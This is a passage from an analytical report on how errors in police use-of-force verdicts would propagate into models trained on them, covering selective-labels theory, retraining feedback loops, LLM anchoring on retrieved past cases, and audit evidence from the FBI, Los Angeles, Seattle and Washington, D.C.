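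A model can also affect how reviewers decide the cases they open. For example, an investigator who sees a high risk score may look harder. The Dutch municipality whose staff investigate every selected recipient in the same way guards against this, but the model still chooses the cases. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates an outcome loop in a recommender system that starts out accurate. Each positive decision raised the chance of a positive outcome by 20%, and each negative one lowered it by the same amount. With retraining, the predictions drifted until they were about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other, and then stayed there.

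### Retraining on accepted cases only

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, combine the selective-labels problem with performative prediction, the study of models that change the population they make predictions about. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, D(θ) for the cases that arise once an institution uses that model, and ℓ for the loss, the penalty for a bad prediction. If the institution is using model φ, a candidate model θ has an average loss of

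J(φ, θ) = E[ℓ(X, Y, θ)], averaged over cases from D(φ)

Retraining means choosing the θ that minimizes this loss, deploying it, and repeating. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the cases that result from its use returns the same model. Earlier theory showed that retraining reaches a stable model if εβ/γ is below 1. ε measures how strongly the population reacts to a change in the model, β measures how sensitive the loss gradient is to the data, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum.

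That theory assumes that the developer sees every outcome. Valdrighi and colleagues instead assume that an outcome becomes visible only when the model's score reaches a threshold. In their main example, a bank can learn whether applicants repay only by lending to them. Opening a case is the police department's equivalent of granting a loan.

They give a small example of how badly retraining can then go. Each applicant has a single feature x, either −1 or 1. The model estimates the chance of repayment as 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), where θ can be anything from 0 to some limit B, and the bank lends when θx is at least 0. Ninety percent of applicants have x = −1 and 10% have x = 1. Every applicant would repay, and nobody changes their behaviour in response to the model.

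If the bank could see every outcome, the average loss would be

0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^(−θ))

This rises with θ throughout the permitted range, so the best choice is θ = 0, a poor model that assigns everyone a 50% chance of repaying.

Now suppose the bank starts with any θ above 0. It lends only to applicants with x = 1, sees all of them repay, and retrains on them alone. The loss is then log(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls as θ grows, so one round of retraining raises θ to B. If B is 5, the new model gives the other 90% of applicants a 0.7% chance of repaying. Its average loss is a nearly perfect 0.007 on the accepted applicants but 4.5 on all applicants, where θ = 0 would give 0.69. Further rounds leave θ at B, because the bank never lends to the applicants whose repayments would show that the model is wrong.

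Since B can be any size, retraining on accepted cases can end up arbitrarily far from the right answer, even when the population does not react to the model. The example is deliberately extreme, so it shows that the usual guarantee fails but not how large the error would be in practice. The result also depends on the starting point, since a bank that began at exactly θ = 0 would lend to everyone, see every outcome and stay there.

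The proposed remedy is to train against the worst plausible outcomes for the cases nobody saw. For each such case, the developer sets a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the chance of a positive outcome. Training then uses, approximately, whichever limit makes the candidate model look worse. Accepted cases keep their recorded outcomes. For a logistic model like the bank's, Valdrighi and colleagues prove that one round of this training lands within

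(R/γ) × E[(1 − O)(u − l)]

of the model that full information would have produced. O is 1 if the outcome was visible and 0 if it was not, and R is the largest size the features can have. The error is therefore small when few cases go unseen or when the limits are close together. If retraining with full information would converge, the robust version eventually stays within a fixed distance of the stable model, although they do not prove that it settles on a single answer.

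Limits of 0 and 1 are always valid but give a weak guarantee. To narrow them, the developer has to assume that similar cases have similar chances of a positive outcome. Suppose the chance can change by at most 0.15 for each unit of distance between two cases. If accepted applicants with certain features repay 30% of the time, a rejected applicant one unit away must have between a 15% and 45% chance of repaying. The developer can't learn the 0.15 figure from accepted cases alone, because two populations with identical accepted cases could have different rejected ones. The developer has to get it from expert knowledge or by accepting some applicants at random.

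Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a simulated lending market with 100,000 applicants per round. When they supplied the correct figure of 0.15, the method finished at a distance of 0.212 from the stable model after 400 rounds. When they estimated the figure from 2,000 randomly accepted applicants, they got 0.287, almost twice the true value, and the method finished at a distance of 0.363, still closer than any competing method.

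Both assumptions are harder to defend for verdicts than for loans. A bank can see whether a loan was repaid, but a police department has only its reviewers' conclusions. Similar cases may also get very different verdicts, for example when only one of two otherwise identical uses of force was filmed.

### A fairness check that always passes

Selection can also hide unequal treatment. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo study several fairness standards under the same restriction. One, equality of opportunity, requires that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan in every group. Suppose each of two groups has 100 such people, and the bank lends to 90 in one group and 50 in the other. The true gap is 40 percentage points. But the bank can only identify people who repay among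 those it lent to, and all of those got a loan, so the measured gap is zero no matter how the bank lends.

The same would happen to a police department that checked whether it was equally likely to investigate real misconduct in every neighbourhood. If it knows about misconduct only from the cases it opened, it will find that it investigated 100% of misconduct in every neighbourhood.

A developer can fill in the missing outcomes with a second model's predictions, but then that model's errors affect the measurement. For the standard that compares how many people in each group would repay, the paper shows that

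measured gap = true gap + (r₁e₁ − r₀e₀)

where r is the share of a group that the bank rejects and e is the average error of the filled-in outcomes among those rejected. An algorithm trained to shrink the measured gap may do so by exploiting these errors while the true gap stays the same.

The proposed algorithm, SELLF, penalises the measured gap and discourages policies that accept and reject very different kinds of people. In simulated lending, four standard algorithms left true gaps in equality of opportunity of between 0.30 and 0.41. SELLF reduced the gap to 0.03, about as low as the 0.05 achieved by an algorithm with access to every outcome. But under SELLF the lender, which started with 1,000 units of money, averaged 1,246 over the simulation, compared with about 1,625 under an algorithm that only maximised profit. In a simulation of school admissions, where decisions had less influence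 on the gap, no algorithm reached the target of 0.05.

The theory behind SELLF requires every kind of applicant to have some chance of acceptance. A version that rejected everyone below a 25% chance of acceptance still kept the gap to 0.05 in lending, so the method can tolerate some violation of this condition.

### Does the loop run away?

The banking example may suggest that such loops always get worse. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives reasons to expect otherwise when outcomes keep arriving for every kind of case. Suppose the average outcome depends partly on the prediction, h, of the model in use:

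E[Y | X] = s(X) + βh(X)

Here s is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, and β is now the strength of the model's influence. If β is between 0 and 1, repeated retraining converges to s/(1 − β) from any starting point. The resulting predictions are inflated but rank cases in the same order as s. If β is larger, a suitable penalty on large predictions restores convergence.

Hardt does not discuss institutional reviews, but we can apply the formula to them. The part that doesn't depend on the model is then what reviewers would conclude without it, which is the truth plus their usual errors. Retraining would preserve those errors without making them worse.

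It would also let better reviewing improve the verdicts, but slowly. Suppose a department appoints new reviewers who, without the model, would find the true rates of unjustified force, 10% for type A and 20% for type B. But they see the model's predictions and give them 80% of the weight. The department reviews every incident and retrains the model each year on the latest verdicts.

| Predicted share unjustified | Type A | Type B |
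|---|---|---|
| Old model | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| After 1 round | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| After 2 rounds | 7.4% | 8.5% |
| After 10 rounds | 9.6% | 18.1% |

The model ranks the two types correctly after two rounds, even though the reviewers mostly defer to it. We can also calculate how much they defer from how quickly the predictions change. The type B prediction rises by 3.6 points in the first round and 2.9 in the second. Dividing the second rise by the first gives 0.8, the weight the reviewers put on the model. Hardt proves that this calculation works in general if the model's influence and everything outside the model stay constant.

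Keeping old verdicts in the training set slows the correction. When the developer uses only the latest verdicts, the remaining error halves about every three rounds. Hardt's result for accumulating data implies that, with the same 80% weight, each halving would eventually take about 32 times as many rounds as had already passed.

Predictions can still distort the ranking if they influence verdicts more for some types of case than for others. Suppose reviewers working alone would find 4% of each type unjustified, but, only for type A, each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the rate of adverse findings because investigators look harder. The prediction for type A then settles at 4% / (1 − 0.5) = 8%, twice the prediction for type B.

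Hardt's results apply when a model changes how often each kind of case appears, but not when it removes a kind entirely. A department that stops reviewing type B incidents violates this condition, and so does the bank that stops lending to applicants with x = −1. Reviewing even a small random share of the low-risk cases would restore the condition.

### When the model reads past verdicts

A loop could also form without retraining if a model looks up past cases before it decides. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* describes a November 2026 experiment with past cases. The researchers paraphrased nine public policies, including Airbnb's refund rules and the US tax authority's rules on penalty relief. They wrote requests under those policies and kept 65 close calls, which the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. For each request, they wrote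 near-copies whose facts clearly called for approval or denial, and showed the model three of these as past cases.

One guest asked for a refund because the hot water in a rented apartment ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek approved the refund in three of six attempts when it saw no past cases. It never approved the refund when it also saw three weaker requests marked "deny". When the researchers changed only those three marks to "approve", it approved the refund all six times.

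The rise averaged 39.1 percentage points over all 65 requests. Of the other six models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the recorded outcomes. GPT-6.1 Sol moved slightly away from them with one set of past cases.

In a separate run, the effect on DeepSeek was 39.0 points. Warning the model that past decisions might have been recorded wrongly reduced the effect to 21.8 points, and telling it not to rely on those decisions at all reduced the effect to 29.1.

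The effect depended heavily on how similar the past cases were. When they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect fell to 6.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. When a keyword search retrieved the cases from a store of 780, reversing every stored outcome moved DeepSeek's decisions 24.9 points towards the reversed outcomes.

The past cases affected the models' decisions even without their recorded outcomes. Seeing cases that deserved approval made all six Claude and GPT models less likely to approve the new request, possibly because the request looked weak by comparison.

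The experiment tested how past cases affect a model that reads them when making a decision. It did not train any model on those cases, so it provides no evidence about what a model would learn from them. It shows that a wrong verdict can affect new decisions as soon as it enters the store. It is less clear whether the error would persist, because the researchers did not add the model's decisions to the store and repeat the process.

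A rough calculation suggests that the effect of the original outcomes would fade. It assumes that each generation of decisions becomes the past cases for the next, and that the effect is proportional to the share of outcomes changed. Reversing all the original outcomes would then shift the next three generations by 39, 15 and 6 points. In the keyword-search test, switching all the retrieved outcomes from "deny" to "approve" had a larger effect of 71 points, which would give shifts of 71, 50 and 36 points. These figures apply to close calls, where a model is easiest to sway.

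Research on AI agents that keep records of their own work comes closer to testing the whole loop. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes how an agent that retrieves a faulty record can repeat the error and then store the result for later tasks. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) point out that deleting a faulty rule from an agent's memory leaves the records of work done under that rule, and the agent may infer the rule again from those records. They found links between earlier and later rules that fit this explanation but do not prove it. They also built an agent that keeps its records but discards the rules it infers after each task. With the model Qwen3-Coder-Next, this agent completed 96% of a set of simulated household tasks, while an agent that stored its rules completed 85%.

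When an institution overturns a wrong verdict on appeal, later decisions that relied on that verdict could remain in the store. Asking a model to recheck those decisions may not help if it can see the original results. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, found that an earlier score left in the prompt influences a model's new judgment of the same item.

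## How often are use-of-force reviews wrong, and how would anyone know?

A police department that clears 98% of its officers' uses of force may have careful officers or lenient reviewers. Reviewers would clear 98% if 2% of uses of force broke the rules and they caught every violation, or if 20% broke the rules and they caught one violation in ten. Most uses of force may well be lawful, so a high clearance rate is not evidence of error by itself. Chicago's 3.1% sustained rate is ambiguous in the same way.

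Suppose a fraction p of cases involve breaches, and reviewers miss a fraction m of those breaches but never condemn proper conduct. They then find breaches in (1 − m)p of cases. A department's records show this product but not p or m separately. To work out p and m, someone has to judge the cleared cases again, or a random sample of them, and must first know what would make a clearance wrong.

### What counts as a wrong verdict

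American courts judge police force by "objective reasonableness", the standard the Supreme Court set in *Graham v. Connor* (1989), and many departments write it into their own policies. The courts weigh the intrusion on the person against the government's need for it. According to the Department of Justice's *Investigation of the Seattle Police Department* (2011), they consider how serious the crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat, and whether the person was resisting arrest or trying to escape. A reviewer has to take the view of a reasonable officer at the scene, without hindsight, and allow for split-second decisions. The Court warned that the test is "not capable of precise definition or mechanical application".

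A terrible outcome does not prove that a clearance was false. An officer who shoots a man holding a phone may have acted lawfully if a reasonable officer would have taken the phone for a gun. The truth, Y*, also depends on what the officer knew at the time, and the officer is often the main witness to that.

An authorised finding that force was in policy is final and settles whether the officer faces discipline, but it can still be wrong because it can contradict the department's written rules. Los Angeles allows its officers to use a TASER only on someone who is violently resisting or poses an immediate threat, and not on someone who merely disobeys. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Non-Categorical Use of Force Investigations* (2022) describes a watch commander who assessed two TASER uses on a fleeing man. The commander wrote that they were "against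 the TASER DIRECTIVE and Department Policy", and in the next sentence recommended finding the force in policy. The first statement makes sense only if the policy is separate from the finding.

Another way to look for errors is to compare similar cases that received different verdicts. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Shooting Incidents in the Department of Justice* (2004) compares two shootings of civilians whom officers had mistaken for suspects. In each, the civilian arrived in a vehicle that matched an informant's description, and the officer rushed the vehicle and fired after apparently seeing the person reach for or hold a gun. Both agencies' review boards applied the Justice Department's deadly force policy, but the US Marshals Service's board found its deputy's shooting unreasonable, while the FBI's board found its agent's reasonable.

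The Inspector General traced the difference to how much of the incident each board considered. The FBI's board asked what the agent believed at the moment of firing. The Marshals' board also asked how the deputy had come to be in that position, including the failure to identify the person first. Neither board had broken its own procedures, so the comparison does not show which verdict was wrong. But "reasonable" meant different things in the two sets of records, so a developer who pooled them would be training a model on answers to two different questions.

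Rules also change. In early 2020, when the Los Angeles incidents took place, the department could treat pressure on a person's neck as a lesser use of force. By the end of that year, it had banned every choke hold and carotid restraint. The same act could therefore have a different Y* in files a year apart, even if reviewers made no mistakes.

### The FBI's shooting reviews

From 1993 to early 2011, FBI agents shot and killed about 70 people and wounded about 80 others, and the bureau ruled all of these shootings justified. Charlie Savage and Michael Schmidt of The New York Times reported this in June 2013, after suing for the bureau's internal records on shootings and obtaining 2,200 pages. The Anchorage Daily News reprinted their article as *In 150 shootings, the FBI deemed its agents faultless*.

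The documents covered 289 deliberate shootings, many of which wounded nobody. The bureau faulted five. One agent fired a warning shot, one fired at a weapon lying on the ground, two fired while chasing fugitives, and one fired at a safe during a demonstration. Fragments from the safe cut some onlookers, but no bullet hit anyone in any of the five cases.

After a shooting, a team of FBI inspectors interviews witnesses, studies the forensic evidence and writes an account. A panel of senior officials then decides whether the shooting complied with policy, which allows agents to fire only if they have reason to believe that someone's life is in imminent danger. In most of the shootings, no other official body investigated.

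Former FBI officials said there were few adverse findings because agents tend to be older and better trained than city police officers and mostly take part in planned operations with overwhelming force. If so, p may really be low. The clearance record is compatible with both this explanation and lenient reviewing.

One case gives a reason to doubt the reviews. In 2002, agents in Maryland stopped a car carrying Joseph Schultz, a 20-year-old whom they mistook for a bank robber, and an agent shot him in the jaw. The bureau later paid $1.3 million to settle his lawsuit. One member of the review panel could not see where the imminent danger had been, but the others voted to clear the agent. (This is probably the FBI case in the 2004 comparison, since the details match, so the two accounts are not separate pieces of evidence.)

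The FBI's written account described a lengthy chase in which Schultz's car "rapidly accelerated". A county detective noted that the car was in a merge lane and had to speed up to join the traffic, and an expert hired for the lawsuit put its top speed at 12 miles an hour. The FBI account also left out Schultz's statement and the disagreement between him and the agent about how he had moved. A model trained on such files would receive the verdict along with a one-sided description of the case, which would contain nothing to make the verdict look odd.

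Independent evidence has also supported the FBI. After agents killed Luqman Ameen Abdullah, a Detroit prayer leader, in 2009, Michigan's attorney general examined the shooting and found physical evidence that corroborated the agents' account. Savage and Schmidt found few such outside reports, and those cases are too few and too unusual to estimate an error rate from.

The five adverse findings do raise the possibility of systematic error, because none of those shootings hit anyone. If about half of the 289 shootings hit someone, roughly the most the figures allow, and hitting someone made no difference to the verdict, there would be about a 3% chance that all five faulted shootings hit no one. If only a third hit someone, the chance would be 13%. Agents may have better grounds when they shoot a person than when they fire a warning shot. Reviewers may also be more reluctant to find fault when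 an injured person could sue. In either case, a model trained on these verdicts would learn that wounding someone is a sign of a proper shooting.

The pattern later had an exception. On a web page that collects the FBI files, Savage writes that in the two decades after 1993 the review process faulted only one shot that hit someone, fired in Queens in 2012. Savage also writes that the bureau overhauled the process in 1993 because reviewers had approved a sniper's fatal shot at Ruby Ridge, Idaho, which the Justice Department later judged improper.

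A newer count gives a similar impression but is harder to interpret. Techdirt's *FBI's Internal Investigations Of Shootings By Agents Clears Agents* (2019) reports that NBC News obtained FBI data showing five adverse findings in 228 shootings from 2011 onwards. This is the source of the claim that the FBI clears its agents 98% of the time. Of the 228 shootings, 81 were deliberate shootings at people or objects, 34 were deliberate shootings of animals, and 113 were accidental discharges. The breakdown does not show which of these groups the five findings belong to, so the bureau could have faulted anywhere from 0% to 6% of the deliberate shootings at people or objects.

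Savage writes that the FBI always treats unintentional shootings as improper, and the 2004 federal review found that the FBI's board recommended at least a three-day suspension for each one. Under that policy, 113 accidental discharges should have led to far more than five adverse findings. The bureau may have changed its practice, or the newer count may use a narrower definition of fault, so the two counts should not be combined into a single clearance rate.

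### A random sample in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles review comes closer to measuring m. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General judged again a random sample of cases that the police department had already decided. The cases involved what the department calls non-categorical force, which includes takedowns, punches and TASERs but not shootings or other deadly force. Non-categorical force makes up about 97% of reported incidents.

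The department divides these incidents into two levels. Level I covers those with a serious injury, an allegation of unauthorised force, or a substantial conflict between the officers' account and other evidence. Level II covers everything else. An uninvolved supervisor investigates the incident, and three levels of command review the file before a central division makes the final decision.

The Inspector General sampled 25 of the 40 Level I incidents and 56 of the 552 Level II incidents from the first three months of 2020, and examined the files, photographs and video. In three of these 81 cases, the department had found that some of the force broke policy, and the Inspector General agreed. The Inspector General judged that the department had wrongly cleared force that broke policy in four others. In one more case, the department's investigation was too poor for the office to decide.

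A simple percentage of the 81 would be misleading because the sample overrepresents Level I cases. Each sampled Level I case represents 1.6 incidents, and each Level II case represents almost ten. All four false clearances were Level II, according to the review's case descriptions, though its summary does not split them by level.

| | Level I | Level II | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the quarter | 40 | 552 | 592 |
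| Cases in the sample | 25 | 56 | 81 |
| Breaches the department found | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| False clearances | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Could not be decided | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Estimated false clearances in the quarter | 0 | 39 | 39 |

The estimate for Level II is 4/56 × 552, or about 39 incidents. That is 6.7% of all 592 incidents, compared with 4.9% in the unweighted sample. If all four had come from Level I, the same calculation would have given 1.1%.

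Weighting the department's own findings in the same way suggests that it caught about 21 breaches. The true breach rate would then be about 10%, compared with 3.6% in the department's verdicts. The department would have missed roughly 65% of breaches and wrongly condemned nobody. The earlier examples assumed this kind of label error, with m well above f.

These figures are rough. With four false clearances among 56 cases, a standard 95% interval for the Level II rate runs from about 2% to 17%. The miss rate is even less certain. At Level II, the department missed four of six breaches, which is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about a fifth to nearly 100%.

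The Inspector General's office agreed with the department's final decision in 76 of the 81 cases, or 94%, and called its system of successive reviews very effective. In about two-thirds of the cases, one level of review had sent the file back for corrections or more information. These findings are consistent with a high miss rate, because when most force is proper, reviewers can be right about nearly every case and still miss most of the breaches.

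### Which cases Los Angeles got wrong

Three of the four false clearances involved a TASER, although only nine of the 81 incidents did. If the errors had fallen on cases at random, the chance of three or more involving a TASER would be about one in 270. That calculation deserves some caution, because the pattern was noticed only after the results were in. Still, the pattern is what systematic error would look like, since the mistakes seem to depend on the kind of force.

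In two of the TASER cases, at least four officers were already holding the person down when one of them used it. In the third, a man who had apparently overdosed tried to leave a hospital with a handcuff hanging from one wrist. The area's commanding officer justified the TASER partly by arguing that the dangling handcuff was a weapon. The Inspector General replied that the man had assaulted nobody and was simply running away.

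The fourth case concerned a handcuffed man who would not sit properly in the back of a police car. For 57 seconds, an officer alternately pressed a forearm and a hand against the man's neck area. The man shouted that he could not breathe, and the officer elbowed him in the face and then punched him in the groin. The department advised the officer to avoid the head, neck and groin where possible, but found the force reasonable.

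TASER cases may also stand out because the TASER directive is unusually specific, so an outside reviewer can point to the rule an officer broke. For punches and holds, more depends on the general test of reasonableness, and a cautious reviewer may accept the department's view in a close case. The Inspector General could therefore have found a larger share of the false clearances in TASER cases, even if they were equally common in other cases.

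The undecided case, at Level I, shows how a bad investigation can prevent a reliable verdict. An officer punched a man in the head three times with a handcuff key sticking out of the officer's fist, and the man bled heavily from a previously injured ear. The investigators never mentioned the key. The department cleared the officer. The Inspector General questioned the punches but could not establish enough facts to decide. Counting the case as another false clearance would raise the weighted estimate only slightly, to 6.9%, because Level I cases are rare.

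An independent re-review can also be wrong. The Los Angeles office relied mainly on evidence the department had gathered, and it could not fill the gaps left by dislodged cameras or interviews that were never held. At least one body camera came off in 35 of the 66 incidents with body-camera footage. The sample was also drawn from reported incidents, so it could not reveal force that officers did not report.

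Some of the evidence had changed during the department's own review. In the hospital case, the officers' first written account mentioned no threat. After reviewers requested a follow-up report, an officer expressed concern that the man might hurt someone with the loose handcuff. The Inspector General praised the practice of sending files back, but warned the department not to use it to supply a justification after the fact. Such an error would be particularly awkward to train a model on, because the final file would contain both the wrong verdict and a reason for it that was absent at the start.

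### Federal reviewers in Seattle

The Justice Department found a much higher rate of improper force when it investigated Seattle's police in 2011. Its experts reviewed a random, stratified sample of the police department's own reports from January 2009 to April 2011 and concluded that nearly 20% of the force was unconstitutional. The figure for batons was 57%, based on half of all recorded baton uses.

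Seattle's supervisors referred only five of about 1,230 reports for further review at any level. None of the cases that the federal experts considered excessive had gone to the office that investigates misconduct. If the 20% rate applied to all the reports, about 246 would have described excessive force. These numbers don't translate directly into a miss rate, because a referral is not a verdict, but they suggest that the internal review rarely looked for breaches.

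In one case, an officer used a baton to pry open the mouth of a man suspected of hiding drugs there. A supervisor recognised that this was an improper use of the baton, but neither the supervisor nor anyone higher up called it unreasonable force. As with the Los Angeles watch commander's assessment, the reviewer noticed the problem but the final verdict left it out. Training a model only on that verdict would omit the reviewer's observation, which is the most useful judgment in the file.

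The Department of Justice also found that officers used stock phrases, such as that a person "took a fighting stance", instead of describing the resistance. It found at least 17 instances in which officers appeared in colleagues' statements but not in the official summary of who had used force. A language model trained on these reports and verdicts might learn that certain phrases predict that an officer will be cleared. This is an inference, but the earlier experiments with trigger words in reward signals make it plausible.

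City officials disputed the 20% figure and asked which cases it came from. Wyoming Public Media (2012) reported that three months later the federal government was still refusing to tell them. In Crosscut's *City of Seattle should brush aside feds' police lawsuit threat* (2012), a researcher trying to reproduce the result from the same reports complained about the secrecy. The criticism matters because a stratified sample needs correct weights, as the Los Angeles case shows. If the experts sampled baton incidents more heavily and did not adjust for it, they would have overstated the overall rate.

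Another attempt to test the figure measured how often officers use force, not how often they use it wrongly. Q13 Fox's *Private study* describes an analysis of 1,240 incidents by Matthew Hickman and Loren Atherley, which found that Seattle officers used force about 2.4 times per 100 arrests. That rate and the figure could both be right, in which case officers would use unconstitutional force about once in every 200 arrests.

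The federal experts had a different role from Seattle's supervisors and applied a different standard. They were judging whether the force was constitutional and whether the government had grounds to demand reform, and some of their judgments are probably open to argument. The rate could also change over time. After years of court-supervised reform, the federal monitor wrote that the vast majority of the force assessed had complied with the agreement, according to The Columbian's *Seattle police killings rose under federal oversight according to data analysis*.

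### Six deaths in Washington, D.C.

Case studies can show where in the process a verdict goes wrong, though they cannot provide an error rate. Starting in 2020, the District of Columbia's auditor commissioned outside lawyers and policing experts to examine how the Metropolitan Police Department had investigated six deaths between 2018 and 2020. The auditor's *Implementation of ODCA's Recommendations for MPD Use of Deadly Force* (2025) summarises the results.

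In the first four cases, all from 2018 and 2019, both the internal investigation and the board's review of it had serious deficiencies. The experts also found tactical errors and failures to calm the situation, which had made deadly force more likely. The department did not begin disciplinary proceedings in any of the four cases.

One of the experts' main recommendations was to investigate more than the moment when an officer used force. This would bring Washington closer to the approach the Marshals' board took in 2004. It might also change verdicts even if officers behaved the same way, since a shooting that looks unavoidable in its last second can look different when reviewers also examine the ten minutes before it.

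In the sixth case, the death of Karon Hylton-Brown in October 2020, the internal investigation did produce an adverse result. After a criminal trial, the department's career staff recommended firing an officer and a lieutenant. President Trump pardoned both in January 2025, and about a month later the police chief rejected the staff's recommendations and agreed to settlements with relatively minor discipline. As with Charlotte's appeals, the label would depend on which stage of the case a developer took it from.

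By September 2025, the department had adopted most of the recommendations in its written orders. The auditor was less sure that officers and investigators were following them, and the experts had to accept the department's assurances on several points. An internal unit set up to check such reforms had done little work on force in recent years, although the chief promised an audit for 2026. A developer should therefore not assume that verdicts improved when the rules did.

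### A change in who investigates

The quality of verdicts also depends on who gathers the evidence, and in cases involving federal immigration agents, who gathers it may have changed in 2026. In July, The New York Times reported that the FBI had told agents around the country that it would stop investigating alleged assaults on Department of Homeland Security officers. The article, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Federal agents were told FBI will no longer investigate ICE confrontations*, relies on unnamed people briefed on the decision. The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security jointly denied any change. CBS News' *FBI shifts immigration agent cases to HSI after recent fatal shootings* cites its own unnamed sources for the same shift.

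According to these reports, the work would pass to Homeland Security Investigations, an arm of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), whose agents are involved in many of the confrontations. When ICE agents shot someone, the FBI was already investigating only whether the person had attacked them first, not whether the agents had broken the law. But those inquiries could still uncover evidence against the agents, and Homeland Security Investigations has no authority to investigate civil-rights violations.

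Court results provide one outside check on agents' accounts. The Times counted more than 550 people charged with assaulting federal officers under the Trump administration. Of the more than 400 cases that had ended, nearly half ended in dismissal, withdrawal or acquittal. This suggests that an agency's belief that its officers were attacked is a weak basis for a training label, although the share of failed cases is not the rate of false accusations, because prosecutors can fail to prove an assault that did happen.

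Some cases may get no outside verdict at all. Sources told CBS News that the FBI was not conducting a civil-rights investigation into an ICE officer's fatal shooting of a man in Biddeford, Maine, on 13 July (*FBI not conducting civil rights investigation into ICE shooting in Maine*). *Trump’s DOJ blocked serious ICE shooting charge over federal prosecutor’s “strongest” objections* (Mannix and Rose, 2026) reports that in another shooting case, the Justice Department blocked a serious charge against an ICE agent over the objections of a federal prosecutor who had planned to bring civil-rights charges.

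If the shift is real, the same finding, such as "no wrongdoing", could appear in records from both before and after July 2026 but come from investigators with different employers and powers.

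## Do appeals and second reviews remove the errors?

An appeal can correct a verdict only if someone with the right to appeal objects to it. In police discipline, the officer is usually the one with that right. Officers have a reason to appeal when reviewers wrongly condemn them, but not when reviewers wrongly clear them. Officers' appeals would therefore never have exposed the four false clearances in the Los Angeles random sample.

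Suppose a department's officers use force 1,000 times and break the rules in 100 of those cases. Reviewers catch 40 of the breaches and also condemn 10 officers who acted properly. Those 10 all appeal, and eight win. Of the 40 officers rightly condemned, 10 appeal and four win.

| | Before appeals | After appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Findings against officers | 50 | 38 |
| Wrong findings against officers | 10 | 2 |
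| False clearances | 60 | 64 |
| All errors | 70 | 66 |

The appeal panel overturned 12 of the 20 findings it heard, or 60%. Applying that rate to all 50 findings would give 30 wrong findings, but only 10 were wrong. The rate also doesn't cover the 950 clearances, 60 of which were wrong.

These appeals did some good, since the total number of errors fell. But the share of cases labelled as breaches also fell, from 5% to 3.8%, when the true share is 10%. If appeals overturn a share a of the wrong findings and a share b of the correct ones, the false-positive rate f and the miss rate m become

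f′ = (1 − a)f

m′ = m + b(1 − m)

Appeals by officers can lower f but never m. In the example, a is 0.8 and b is 0.1, so f drops from 1.1% to 0.2% while m rises from 60% to 64%. If reviewers rarely condemn anyone wrongly, appeals have little to correct and can still do harm by raising m.

### Who judges a shooting in Los Angeles

A Los Angeles police shooting goes through several reviews before anyone can appeal. *Ten-Year Overview of Categorical Use of Force Investigations, Policy, and Training* (2016), a report by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, describes the sequence. A specialised detective division investigates, and a five-member board, including one member of the officer's own rank, votes on a recommendation to the chief of police. The chief then makes a recommendation to the commission, which consists of five civilians appointed by the mayor. The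 Inspector General's staff follow the case throughout and send the commission a separate recommendation. The commission decides whether the shooting was in policy (within the department's rules) or out of policy, but only the chief has authority over discipline.

The commission reviews every shooting, whether or not anyone objects, so it can catch false clearances that an officer would never appeal. Law Officer's *Civilian Panel Cites Tactics Failure In Half Of LAPD Shootings* (2017), which reprints part of a Los Angeles Times analysis, reports that the commission reviewed 46 shootings in 2016 and ruled eight unjustified. The chief had cleared the officers in three of those eight. Those three were only about 7% of all the shootings reviewed, but a developer who used the chief's recommendations as labels would have missed three of the eight shootings ruled unjustified.

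Such disagreements still happen. *LAPD commission overrules chief's finding in shooting at Weezer bassist's ex* (Jany, 2026) reports that the chief found two officers justified in shooting at Jillian Lauren, an author who had fired a gun during a standoff in her backyard. The commission unanimously disagreed, the second time in recent months that it had overruled the chief on a police shooting.

The *2024 Los Angeles Police Department Use of Force Year-End Review* has the latest annual figures. They count findings on lethal force for individual officers, so one shooting can produce several findings. The review leaves out figures for 2024 because the commission was due to decide most of that year's cases in 2025.

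| Year of shooting | In policy | Out of policy | Share out of policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 26 | 13 | 33% |
| 2021 | 38 | 14 | 27% |
| 2022 | 37 | 19 | 34% |
| 2023 | 52 | 14 | 21% |

These totals give the outcomes without the chief's recommendations, so they do not measure disagreement. The drop in 2023 may be due to better conduct, chance, or different reviewers, since three commissioners joined that year.

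The commission's review is more independent than a supervisor's, but like the random-sample review, it relies on evidence the department gathered. The Inspector General's presence at the scene is meant to reduce the risk this creates.

### Sixty-six officers and several possible labels

The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General's *Discipline Resulting from Out of Policy Officer-Involved Shootings, 2015-2020* (2022) covers what happened after the commission ruled against an officer. It includes 45 incidents in which 66 officers each fired at least one shot that the commission found out of policy. They fired 301 rounds, and the commission faulted 228 of them. Police gunfire killed 20 of the 54 people the officers were confronting, wounded 12 more, and killed a hostage. By contrast, none of the five faulted shootings in the FBI's older record hit anyone.

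Until 2008, an out-of-policy finding automatically opened a disciplinary complaint. Since then, the chief has been able to choose retraining, a formal notice to correct deficiencies, a complaint investigation, or some combination. All 66 officers had to retrain. The chief opened complaints against 37 of them, and members of the public filed complaints against another 22, so the department investigated 59 officers. It sustained at least one allegation against 40.

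One of those 40 shows that a "sustained" label may carry little information about the shooting itself. The department sustained an allegation of neglect of duty against this officer but never framed or investigated one about the lethal force. A developer who coded every sustained complaint as improper force would give this case the label that the commission's finding supports, but because of the neglect allegation rather than any departmental finding about the force.

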